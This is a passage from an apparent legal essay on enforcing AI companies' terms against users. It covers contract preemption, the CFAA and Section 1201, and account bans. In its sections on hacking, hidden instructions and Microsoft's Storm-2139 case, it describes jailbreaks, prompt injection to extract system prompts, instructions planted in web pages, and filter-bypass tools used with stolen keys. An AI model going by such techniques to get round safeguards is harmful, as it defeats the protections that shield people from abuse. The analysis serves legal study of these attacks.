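That leaves contract, and American courts disagree about how far a contract can control material that the company doesn't own. The most influential case in favor of contracts is ProCD v. Zeidenberg (Seventh Circuit, 1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a license that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Copyright doesn't protect bare telephone listings, but the court enforced the license. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a simple contract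 between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. On this view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract.

Many courts follow ProCD, but the Second and Sixth Circuits don't, and the Ninth, which covers California, may not either. In ML Genius v. Google (2022), the Second Circuit considered a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, because a promise not to reproduce text protects essentially the same right as copyright.

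Copyright law can block a claim even over material it doesn't protect, because Congress left certain things, such as facts and ideas, free for anyone to use. That freedom would mean little if a website could restrict their use with a line in its terms.

Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, took this reasoning further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024). Bright Data had scraped public posts from X, meaning that it collected them automatically, and sold the data. X sued for breach of its terms, among other claims. Most courts in such cases ask whether the contract creates a right equivalent to copyright, which is called express preemption. Alsup asked whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, which is called conflict preemption. He held that it would:

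- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, which doesn't entitle X to stop other people from copying them.
- X's terms would take away the public's right to fair use, which allows some copying without permission.
- X was trying to control material that Congress had left free, such as usernames and likes.

Alsup concluded that X was trying to create its own "private copyright system" through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished this from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate, and he accepted that state privacy laws serve a different purpose. In November 2024 he let X proceed with an amended claim alleging that scraping had caused server failures, a harm that doesn't depend on owning the posts.

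Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges. But even courts that follow ProCD could adopt it, because Easterbrook's opinion never addressed conflict preemption, although the parties had argued it.

### Bans on competing and bans on harm

Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing are the most likely of the common AI terms to fail. Suppose a startup collects ChatGPT's answers and uses them to train a rival chatbot. OpenAI's terms forbid this, but if OpenAI sued, it would be trying to control the reuse of text it doesn't own and has told its users they can keep. That is very close to what Genius tried to do. Alsup's objections would apply too, including the one about fair use, which AI companies rely on when they train models on other people's work. A court could also refuse to enforce the ban because it restricts competition.

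Bans on harmful use have better prospects because they target more than copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies to real people on social media as part of a disinformation campaign. The group copies text that OpenAI doesn't own, so copyright law might preempt a contract claim. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, and would have no complaint if someone copied the same text for a class on propaganda. Many courts allow a state-law claim if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

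Courts have made a similar distinction in cases about a person's likeness. In Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2001), the clothing company published a photograph of surfers in its catalog, named them, and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers' claims proceed because Abercrombie had used their identities to sell clothes, which went beyond republishing a photograph.

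Some terms labeled "responsible use" are really about copying, so copyright law may preempt them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, used to warn users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Henderson and Lemley think a court might well find such a claim preempted, because the company would be using a contract to enforce someone else's copyright.

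xAI's claim against Harwood is about as far from copying as a claim over AI output can be. It concerns the privacy and sexual exploitation of the people in the photographs, and would be just as strong if copyright didn't exist. The location helps xAI as well. The law professor Guy Rub counted the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, among the courts that follow the ProCD approach. That court did hold in Vault v. Quaid (1988) that federal law preempted a state statute allowing software companies to ban decompiling, which means working backward from a program to its code. But a ban on studying software has little in common with a ban on abusive images. Harwood would do better to challenge xAI's proof of loss.

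### People outside the contract

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. If a user posts a model's output online and someone else misuses it, the company usually can't sue that person for breach. Engadget reports that Harwood possessed and distributed illegal material. If he passed on any of the Grok images, xAI would have no contract claim against the recipients merely because they received them, though criminal law would still apply to them.

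This is a bigger weakness for open models, whose developers want people to share the weights. A copy can pass between many people, and Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. Traditional open-source licenses solve this problem through copyright. Anyone who copies the program needs permission, which comes with conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, someone who gets them from a third party may not need permission at all.

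Meta tried to control the spread of its Llama model in 2023 by sending copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

### Suing over a jailbreak that hurt nobody

A claim based only on an anti-bypass clause would be very different from xAI's. If the tester who jailbroke a chatbot to get a school-level chemistry answer and then reported the flaw had ticked a box accepting OpenAI's terms, OpenAI could prove the contract and the breach, but it would struggle to show a loss. Her prompts cost very little to process, and if she has a subscription, she has already paid for them. The company's engineers may have spent a day fixing the flaw, but they would presumably have wanted to fix it anyway.

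In most American states, someone who proves a breach but no loss can recover nominal damages, often a dollar. A company could write a fixed penalty for jailbreaking into its terms, but courts generally refuse to enforce sums out of proportion to any likely loss. An injunction would normally require proof that the user threatens harm that money can't repair, which is harder to show if she has stopped and the company can close her account without a court order.

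An indemnity like xAI's covers costs related to the user's "violation of these Terms". Read literally, it could make a tester pay the company's legal fees for suing her, which would be far more than any loss she caused. Courts often limit indemnities to claims by outsiders unless the wording is clear, and no outsider has a claim in this example. Still, few people would want to hire a lawyer to find out whether the indemnity applies to them. Henderson and Lemley report that they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and a threat can deter users even if the company would recover only a dollar by suing.

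Preemption is harder to predict for anti-bypass clauses than for clauses against harmful uses. An anti-bypass clause restricts how a user gets an answer, regardless of what she does with it, so it doesn't look much like copyright. A court following ProCD would probably enforce it. A judge who agreed with Alsup might ask what the clause protects in each case. The company could point to public safety if the jailbreak produced instructions for making a weapon. But if it produced a page from a chemistry textbook, the company would be using a contract to keep people from information that it doesn't own and that is available in any library.

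The company has a stronger case if the jailbreak causes real damage. A business that sells jailbreaks to fraudsters might have enough money to be worth suing, and the company could claim the cost of dealing with the fraud. The company would still have to show that the seller had accepted its terms and that the sales caused the loss.

### Why companies rarely sue

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model maker had sought money or an injunction for a breach of such terms. xAI has since asked for both. Henderson and Lemley had predicted lawsuits, but they expected companies to enforce bans on competing long before bans on harmful use. xAI's suit against Harwood instead sought to enforce a ban on harmful use. xAI may not have sued purely for the public's benefit, since it was itself facing lawsuits over Grok's images.

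AI companies are some of the richest in the world, so cost doesn't explain why they didn't sue users earlier. Henderson and Lemley suggest that winning such a case could hurt an AI company more than it helps. Many websites now forbid the use of their content for training, and a strong precedent for enforcing online terms would help those websites sue AI companies. Losing would also hurt the company, since it could encourage other courts to adopt Alsup's reasoning.

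xAI has less reason to hesitate. It owns X, which has tried hard to stop other companies from scraping its posts and would benefit if courts took online terms more seriously. Google has mixed interests of a similar kind. It owns YouTube, whose terms forbid scraping, but according to Henderson and Lemley it hasn't sued the companies that scrape the site, perhaps because its own AI business depends on other people's data.

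### Contracts or statutes

Some scholars are more comfortable with private terms. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2024) argue for standard restrictions on harmful use that developers can adapt to their own models. This would mean better terms, but it doesn't solve the problem of enforcing them. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts is more favorable to companies on enforcement. Henderson and Lemley call its position "rather extreme" because they read it as treating a visit to a website as acceptance of the terms.

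Rub's position is more mixed. In *Copyright Survives* (2017), he found that most of the federal appeals courts that had considered the question followed ProCD, but he didn't think this had destroyed copyright. He later welcomed Alsup's decision in Bright Data and argued that courts should look more often at whether a contract conflicts with the aims of federal law. Under such a test, a court could uphold a narrow ban on impersonating people but strike down a ban on building competing models.

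Henderson and Lemley see some value in enforceable terms too. The First Amendment prevents American governments from banning much hateful or false speech, but a company can forbid customers to produce it with its model. They would still rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful. Companies write their terms alone, with their own interests in mind, and can choose not to enforce them. A statute goes through a public process and binds people who never accepted any terms, and public authorities can enforce it. In 2024, for example, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

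The Harwood case supports their view. South Carolina didn't need xAI's terms to arrest him, about five months before the company sued. If the state proves its charges, he could go to prison, a punishment no contract can impose. It is harder to rely on a statute when a company forbids something legal, such as writing erotica with Claude. Only Anthropic would enforce that rule, and few people outside the company would have reason to mind if it didn't.

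## Whether bypassing safeguards counts as hacking or circumvention

Breaking a contract can cost a user money, but it isn't a crime. Hacking is a crime, and two American statutes could conceivably make jailbreaking one too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes access to a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of federal copyright law forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies can also sue under both statutes without proving that the defendant accepted their terms.

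Maximum prison terms under the CFAA range from one to 20 years, according to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Violating Section 1201 is a crime only if done willfully and for profit, which excludes most researchers. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, but companies can still sue.

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The Supreme Court has suggested that only losses from technological harm count, such as the cost of repairing corrupted files. The tester who jailbroke a chatbot for a chemistry answer probably didn't cause any such losses.

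### Van Buren and hiQ

The part of the CFAA most relevant to jailbreaks covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Courts have applied it to practically any computer connected to the internet. "Without authorization" describes an outsider, such as a thief using somebody else's password, while "exceeds authorized access" describes an insider who may use the computer but goes beyond that permission. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT from her own account is an insider, so the dispute is about what counts as exceeding authorized access.

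Courts used to disagree about when someone exceeds authorized access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Many held that people did so whenever they used a computer for something its owner had forbidden. On that reading, breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime. Henderson and Lemley describe how companies spent years using the statute to sue people who broke their terms.

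The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was caught in an FBI sting taking money to look up a license plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as whether the gates are up or down. If a person may enter an area of the computer, such as a file, folder or database, the gate is up and the person's purpose is irrelevant. The majority worried that the broader reading would criminalize embellishing an online dating profile.

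This puts most harmful-use rules outside the CFAA. A fraudster who asks Claude for a phishing email breaks Anthropic's rules but doesn't hack Anthropic. If he uses code that Claude wrote to break into a bank's computer, he may well violate the CFAA, but by hacking the bank rather than Anthropic.

In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether a gate must be technical, like a password, or can be contractual. Partly for that reason, the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the old disagreement among the courts as not completely resolved. A term such as "no customer may use this model without our approval" might count as a gate, because it controls who can use the model. A ban on jailbreaking is harder to classify, because it restricts how people phrase requests to a model they are already allowed to use.

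The Ninth Circuit dealt with a simpler situation in hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ, a data company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles and kept going after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2019 the court held that this probably didn't violate the CFAA, because no login protected the pages. Sacharoff called the ruling a bombshell in the *William & Mary Law Review*. The Supreme Court sent the case back after Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. On LinkedIn's contract claim, however, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken the user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

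hiQ is a helpful precedent for people who use a chatbot that doesn't require an account. Many chatbots do require one, though, and the company can cancel it. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company accessed Facebook without authorization when it carried on after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A tester who opens a new account after a ban may therefore run a greater risk under the CFAA than she did when she wrote the jailbreak.

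### The forbidden parts of a model

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who jailbreaks a chatbot gains access without authorization, because the user deliberately gets around the code that determines what the chatbot will and won't produce. Kilovaty compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker manipulates a database into revealing restricted records. The law professor Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty sees a strong case for treating prompt injection the same way. On this view, it matters little that the model composes its answer on the spot, because the user still obtains information from someone else's computer.

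Kilovaty acknowledges a weakness in the argument. In Kerr's account, getting past a safeguard is a crime only if the safeguard is a real barrier rather than a mere "speed bump". Refusals that an amateur can defeat by rewording a request look a lot like speed bumps. Kilovaty suggests that courts might instead have to consider the user's intent and how dangerous the output was. That may be sensible policy, but it isn't the test in the CFAA, which doesn't distinguish dangerous information from information that is merely confidential. The statute does make some offenses more serious if the information is worth more than $5,000, but the value of bomb-making instructions is hard to determine.

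Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, are less certain. They start with a typical chatbot, in which a filter checks the request, the application adds hidden instructions, the model writes an answer, and a second filter checks the answer. They think a user who had no right to use the system is clearly liable for extracting information, however good her intentions. If the user has an account, her liability depends on whether the box she types in and the model behind it are separate "areas" of the computer.

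Albert and colleagues find support in Van Buren both for and against treating jailbreaking as hacking. In one passage, the Court wrote of "entering" an area. A jailbreaker doesn't enter anything, but gets the model to reveal information from the outside. Elsewhere, the Court wrote of obtaining information located in areas that are off limits, which might cover a jailbreaker, who obtains something the company meant to withhold. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case for liability, but not a definitive one.

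They also suggest that treating the model as one powerful database would widen liability. This is puzzling because, if the whole model is a single area that the user is allowed to query, there is no off-limits area for her to enter.

Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call bypassing safeguards hacking. The user asks a question that the model will answer, though its maker would rather it didn't, and she doesn't break through code or fake a password to do so. In their view she has misused a system that she may lawfully use, and Van Buren put misuse outside the statute. The user's case is even stronger with an open model, because someone who has downloaded the weights already has the entire model and gains no new access by removing its refusals.

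For most jailbreaks, Henderson and Lemley have the better argument. A model composes its answer to a chemistry question the same way it composes any other answer, rather than retrieving it from restricted storage. A SQL injection, by contrast, typically exposes existing records that belong to somebody else.

However, some ways of manipulating AI do resemble that. An insurance company might connect a chatbot to its customer files and instruct it to show people only their own. A customer who tricks the chatbot into opening a stranger's file has obtained the sort of information the Court meant when it mentioned files, folders and databases. It would be odd if he escaped liability because he obtained the file by asking a chatbot for it.

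### Lawsuits over hidden instructions

A chatbot's hidden instructions, often called its system prompt, are a harder case. They exist before the user arrives and the company wants them kept secret, but the model processes them every time it answers. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to get at OpenEvidence's trade secrets. The claims included breach of contract and violations of the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201.

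Pathway (2025) replied that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence hadn't shown that Pathway obtained any "computer information". JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway also argued that prompting a chatbot through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. This was a serious defense, because trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway alleged OpenEvidence had itself opened accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretenses.

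The dispute ended without a reported ruling on these arguments. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). About a week later it settled with another competitor, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), which left only the suit against Doximity.

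AI companies sometimes use the word "hacked" without suing anyone for hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a New York court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright claims and offered the prompts as an explanation for why ChatGPT had reproduced Times articles.

### Damage to the system

Another part of the CFAA doesn't depend on access. It forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending a "program, information, code, or command." *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that this provision applies equally to insiders and outsiders. In Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that a union's flood of calls and emails could count as damage because it made a company's phones and email harder to use.

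Albert and colleagues think a prompt could also count if it disabled a chatbot for other people or corrupted its answers to them. Merely extracting a forbidden answer probably wouldn't, because courts generally don't treat the disclosure of information as damage. Planting instructions in a web page raises a further difficulty, because the person whose AI assistant reads the page is the one who sends them to the model, without knowing it. A prosecutor would have to treat that person as the attacker's unwitting tool, which would be a new theory.

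In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority relied on this provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to try to stop MIT students from giving a talk about how to ride the Boston subway for free. The judge doubted that the provision covered a talk to an audience, and the case later settled. Albert and colleagues expect a claim based on a plain English sentence to face similar doubts. The First Amendment might also protect some prompts, but courts give less protection to words that work mainly as commands to a machine, which could include jailbreaks.

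### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, when film and music companies wanted to stop people from breaking the encryption on their products. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools for that purpose. A separate rule covers tools that defeat copy protection. To use Section 1201 against a jailbreaker, an AI company therefore has to identify a copyrighted work and a technical measure that protects it.

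The answer that a jailbreak produces is a poor candidate for the copyrighted work that the statute protects, because probably nobody owns it. The company might argue instead that its model has memorized copyrighted books and that its refusals control access to them. Henderson and Lemley expect this argument to fail. Under the statute, an access control normally requires the user to apply some information or process with the copyright owner's authority, such as typing a password. A refusal involves no such step, and people sometimes get past one by accident. The argument would also be embarrassing for companies facing copyright lawsuits, because they would have to tell a judge that their models store other people's books.

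OpenAI has since won a ruling that makes this argument harder for AI companies to use. The publisher Ziff Davis accused it of circumvention for ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Judge Sidney Stein rejected that claim in December 2025, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue for a broad definition of an access control. But the ruling doesn't settle whether a model's refusal counts as one, because a refusal withholds the answer and is therefore more of an obstacle than a robots.txt file.

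The most direct official opinion on jailbreaking came from the US Copyright Office. The Office advises the Librarian of Congress, who can exempt some activities from the ban on circumvention every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their methods. The Justice Department and several researchers also called for exemptions. Opponents replied that the supporters hadn't produced enough evidence.

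The U.S. Copyright Office seemed unsure from the start that researchers needed an exemption. At an April 2024 hearing, an official asked the supporters which copyrighted works they had in mind and how their activities qualified as circumvention (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

That October, in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The researchers didn't get their exemption, but the Office had concluded that jailbreak prompts and prompt injection don't amount to circumvention under Section 1201, so researchers who used them didn't need one.

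The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls this reasoning "actually good news". The same conclusion covered opening a new account after a ban, which is safer under Section 1201 than under the CFAA. *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, by HackerOne, a company that helps organizations find security flaws, adds rate limits to the things testers can get around without violating Section 1201.

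Courts don't have to agree with the Office. If a judge disagreed, a researcher would have no exemption of this kind to rely on before the next round, due in 2027. Even an exemption would not have protected her from a claim under the CFAA or for breach of contract. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reported that the Office considered Section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental policy issues with new technologies. The Office thought Congress and other agencies might be better placed to deal with research on AI.

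### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Two months after the Office published its conclusion, Microsoft sued under both statutes. It accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen keys to make forbidden images with the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's business customers access to OpenAI's models.

According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using keys belonging to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate prohibited content. Microsoft told the court that it didn't know precisely how the thieves had obtained all of the keys. Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* traces them to credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources.

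Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators allegedly wrote software that let people with little technical skill request images through the stolen keys and helped them get around the filters. Providers adapted the software and resold access, often at several levels of service and price, along with instructions for making illicit content. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. Each request used up credit in the accounts of the customers whose keys had been stolen. Microsoft says it cut off the network's access by canceling and replacing the keys.

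Microsoft filed the case under seal in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The original defendants were ten people Microsoft couldn't name. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. Microsoft reports that some members then posted personal information about its lawyers online, and that suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame other members.

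On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to refile them. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to American and foreign law enforcement.

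Microsoft made six kinds of claim, in seven counts:

- The CFAA claim accuses the defendants of using the service without authorization.
- Two counts under Section 1201 cover circumventing access controls and supplying tools for doing so.
- A trademark claim concerns hidden data in the images that identified Microsoft as their source.
- A claim under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, alleges an enterprise based on wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials.
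- Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings, in this case Microsoft's computers.
- Tortious interference means wrongly disrupting someone else's contracts. Microsoft says the defendants did this by draining its customers' accounts.

Microsoft didn't sue for breach of contract, though it quoted its customer agreement and code of conduct at length. Its contract was with the customers, not the thieves. The statutes it sued under don't require a contract with the defendant, and they offer more money. A company can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention under Section 1201 without proving its actual loss. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million on that count alone. Under RICO, a company that wins can recover three times its losses.

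Microsoft's trespass claim, brought under Virginia law, is harder to assess. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court required proof of injury to the computer itself or the owner's interest in it, which an ordinary prompt wouldn't cause. Henderson and Lemley consider the law outside California less clear.

Microsoft has not announced a final judgment, and there appears to be no published ruling on whether bypassing its filters was unlawful in itself. The early court orders don't help much with that question, since Microsoft obtained them before it had named anyone who could argue the other side.

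### What the stolen keys prove

Most of Microsoft's case depends on the stolen keys. Its CFAA claim rests on the service not being open to everyone on the internet and requiring customers to identify themselves to get in. In Van Buren's terms, the gates are clearly down. Even before that ruling, the Ninth Circuit had upheld a former employee's conviction for using another employee's password, a decision discussed in the *Harvard Law Review* comment *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017).

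Microsoft's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is that the defendants used its service without authorization, so they would be just as liable if they had requested only harmless images. Microsoft brought this claim even against three of the unnamed defendants, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark and don't seem to have made anything that broke its content rules.

Microsoft relies on the bypassing of its safeguards mainly in its Section 1201 circumvention claim, and even there it is a secondary argument. The company's main argument is that the keys are the access control. This is plausible, because a customer needs Microsoft's permission to use a key, and the key gives access to software that Microsoft wrote. Microsoft alleges in one sentence that the defendants also circumvented its content filters and so reached parts of the software otherwise closed to them.

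Microsoft can point to a work that it may own, because it claims copyright in the filtering software. But getting a forbidden picture past the filter doesn't give a person access to the filter's code. The Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts aren't circumvention also counts against Microsoft.

Microsoft would have a much weaker case against a paying customer who bypassed the same filters from his own account, because he wouldn't have stolen anyone's credentials or spent anyone else's money. The trademark claim might survive if he shared the images. Under the CFAA, Microsoft would have to argue that the filters closed off a separate area of the system. It would, however, have a contract that he had accepted, which it lacked against Storm-2139.

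Microsoft said it hoped to set a precedent in the fight against misuse of AI. But few lawyers doubted that it is illegal to break into an AI service with stolen credentials, so a win based on the stolen keys would set little new precedent.

### British law

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence for the basic offense is two years. Using a stolen key would easily qualify, but it is less clear whether a jailbreak from one's own account would. In DPP v Bignell (1997), on facts much like Van Buren's, the High Court held that police officers who obtained car records for private reasons hadn't committed this offense. In a 1999 case involving an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind.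 That ruling would count against a customer who tricks a chatbot into opening a stranger's file. In an ordinary jailbreak, a prosecutor could argue that the user had permission to run the model only with its safeguards working. The user could reply that she was allowed to use the model, and that it wrote an answer for her instead of opening anything she wasn't allowed to see.

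## Account suspension and whether the terms deter misuse

Lawsuits like xAI's against Terry Wayne Harwood are rare. The usual penalty for breaking an AI company's terms is losing the account, and Anthropic alone now closes millions of accounts a year. It is unclear whether losing an account discourages anyone, because the person can often open another within minutes.

### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company runs several Claude models alongside the conversation, each specially prompted or trained to detect a particular kind of harm.

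At OpenAI, trained staff then assess the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They decide whether it broke the rules, whether the user might be about to commit violence, and whether the case needs a more detailed review. Human review can help because a crime novelist and a stalker can type the same sentence, and software may not be able to tell them apart. But it is slow. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and people probably couldn't have reviewed most of them before the ban.

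For many violations, the next step is a warning. OpenAI's help pages list attempts to bypass safety filters as one reason for a warning. The warning doesn't itself restrict the account, but OpenAI may close the account if the violations continue. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts seem to break its usage policy. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, it bases these warnings on the level of violations across the whole account.

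Business customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service get more leeway. When Microsoft confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer. It usually lets them explain or fix the problem before suspending them, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

OpenAI can suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the violation and the user's record among the factors the company considers. In serious cases, the company may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

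The user can then appeal. OpenAI includes a link in the email announcing its decision, while Anthropic asks people to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is roughly one for every ten appeals, compared with one for every 24 in the second half of 2024. The error rate among all bans is probably much lower than one in ten, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but someone banned by mistake could still lose months of work.

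Some banned users come back. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it, but the company didn't tell the police because staff didn't see credible and imminent planning, which it then required for a referral. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in February that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

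### What the enforcement figures count

The latest figures from the three companies look like this:

| Company | Period | Accounts banned or suspended | Child-protection reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 15,079 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | no total on its transparency page | 126,597 |
| xAI | 2026, up to its July complaint | 52,222 | 73,604 |

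The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that passes them to the police. OpenAI's number comes from its *Trust & transparency* page. xAI gave its numbers in its complaint against Harwood. In a sentence quoted by KEYT (2026), a California television station, xAI added that its reports had led to at least 244 arrests. Stanciuc noted that xAI chose to disclose these figures in a lawsuit it had brought itself.

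xAI's figures are also hard to reconcile with what it had told the US Senate. On April 22, Fernández (2026), who handles the company's government relations in the Americas, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that xAI had already submitted more than 127,000 reports in 2026. The complaint gave a total of 73,604 almost three months later. xAI doesn't appear to have explained the difference. Part of it may be double counting, because the letter also mentions that by January 10 the company had resubmitted earlier reports on 28,255 users with more complete information.

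OpenAI may also file several reports about the same user or image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the total isn't a count of offenders. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known images. Those reports are about people uploading illegal material to Claude, which is a different problem from getting an AI model to create it.

Counts of penalties have similar problems. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company's European figures may include several actions against a single piece of content, and that they list warnings under suspensions. The letter cautions that such data may not be comparable between companies or over time.

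The trend in Anthropic's account bans is weak evidence of whether its terms deter misuse. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half. The total then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million.

Misuse may have risen sharply in early 2026, or Anthropic may have become much better at detecting it. Claude may also have had more users, or the same people may have opened more fake accounts each time they lost one. Some of the bans were unrelated to harmful use, since Anthropic also closes accounts opened from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million bans were for that reason.

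None of these numbers measures deterrence, because a company can't count the people who decide not to misuse its model. A company that banned nobody might have users who all follow the rules, or it might not be looking for violations. To measure deterrence, a company would have to compare how much misuse occurs with the rule to how much would occur without it.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

An account ban can deter people, meaning that they don't try to misuse the model because they fear the consequences. It can also incapacitate them, meaning that they would still like to misuse the model but can't because the company has removed their access. A ban deters people only if they would mind losing the account, and it incapacitates them only until they find another way in.

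On January 6, 2026, Elon Musk warned on X that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. According to xAI's complaint, Harwood kept making his images until February 18. That doesn't prove the warning failed, because he may never have seen it, and anyone it did deter wouldn't appear in a complaint.

A simple model from economics helps to show whom a ban is likely to deter. It goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people weighing costs against benefits. Let *g* be what a user expects to gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of being caught, and *s* the cost of the sanction to that user. The user tries if

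*g* > *p* × *s*

Deterrence depends on the values the user believes. Someone who thinks nobody is watching puts *p* at zero, however good the company's monitoring software is.

The following three users are hypothetical. The first wants a model to write a fake letter from a bank and has a free account under a false name. The second runs a business whose product depends on the model and has thought of a way to bypass a safeguard that interferes with a new feature. The third is an academic who wants to test whether the safeguards work and publish the result.

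| Invented user | Gain (*g*) | Chance of being caught (*p*) | Cost of suspension (*s*) | *p* × *s* | Tries? |
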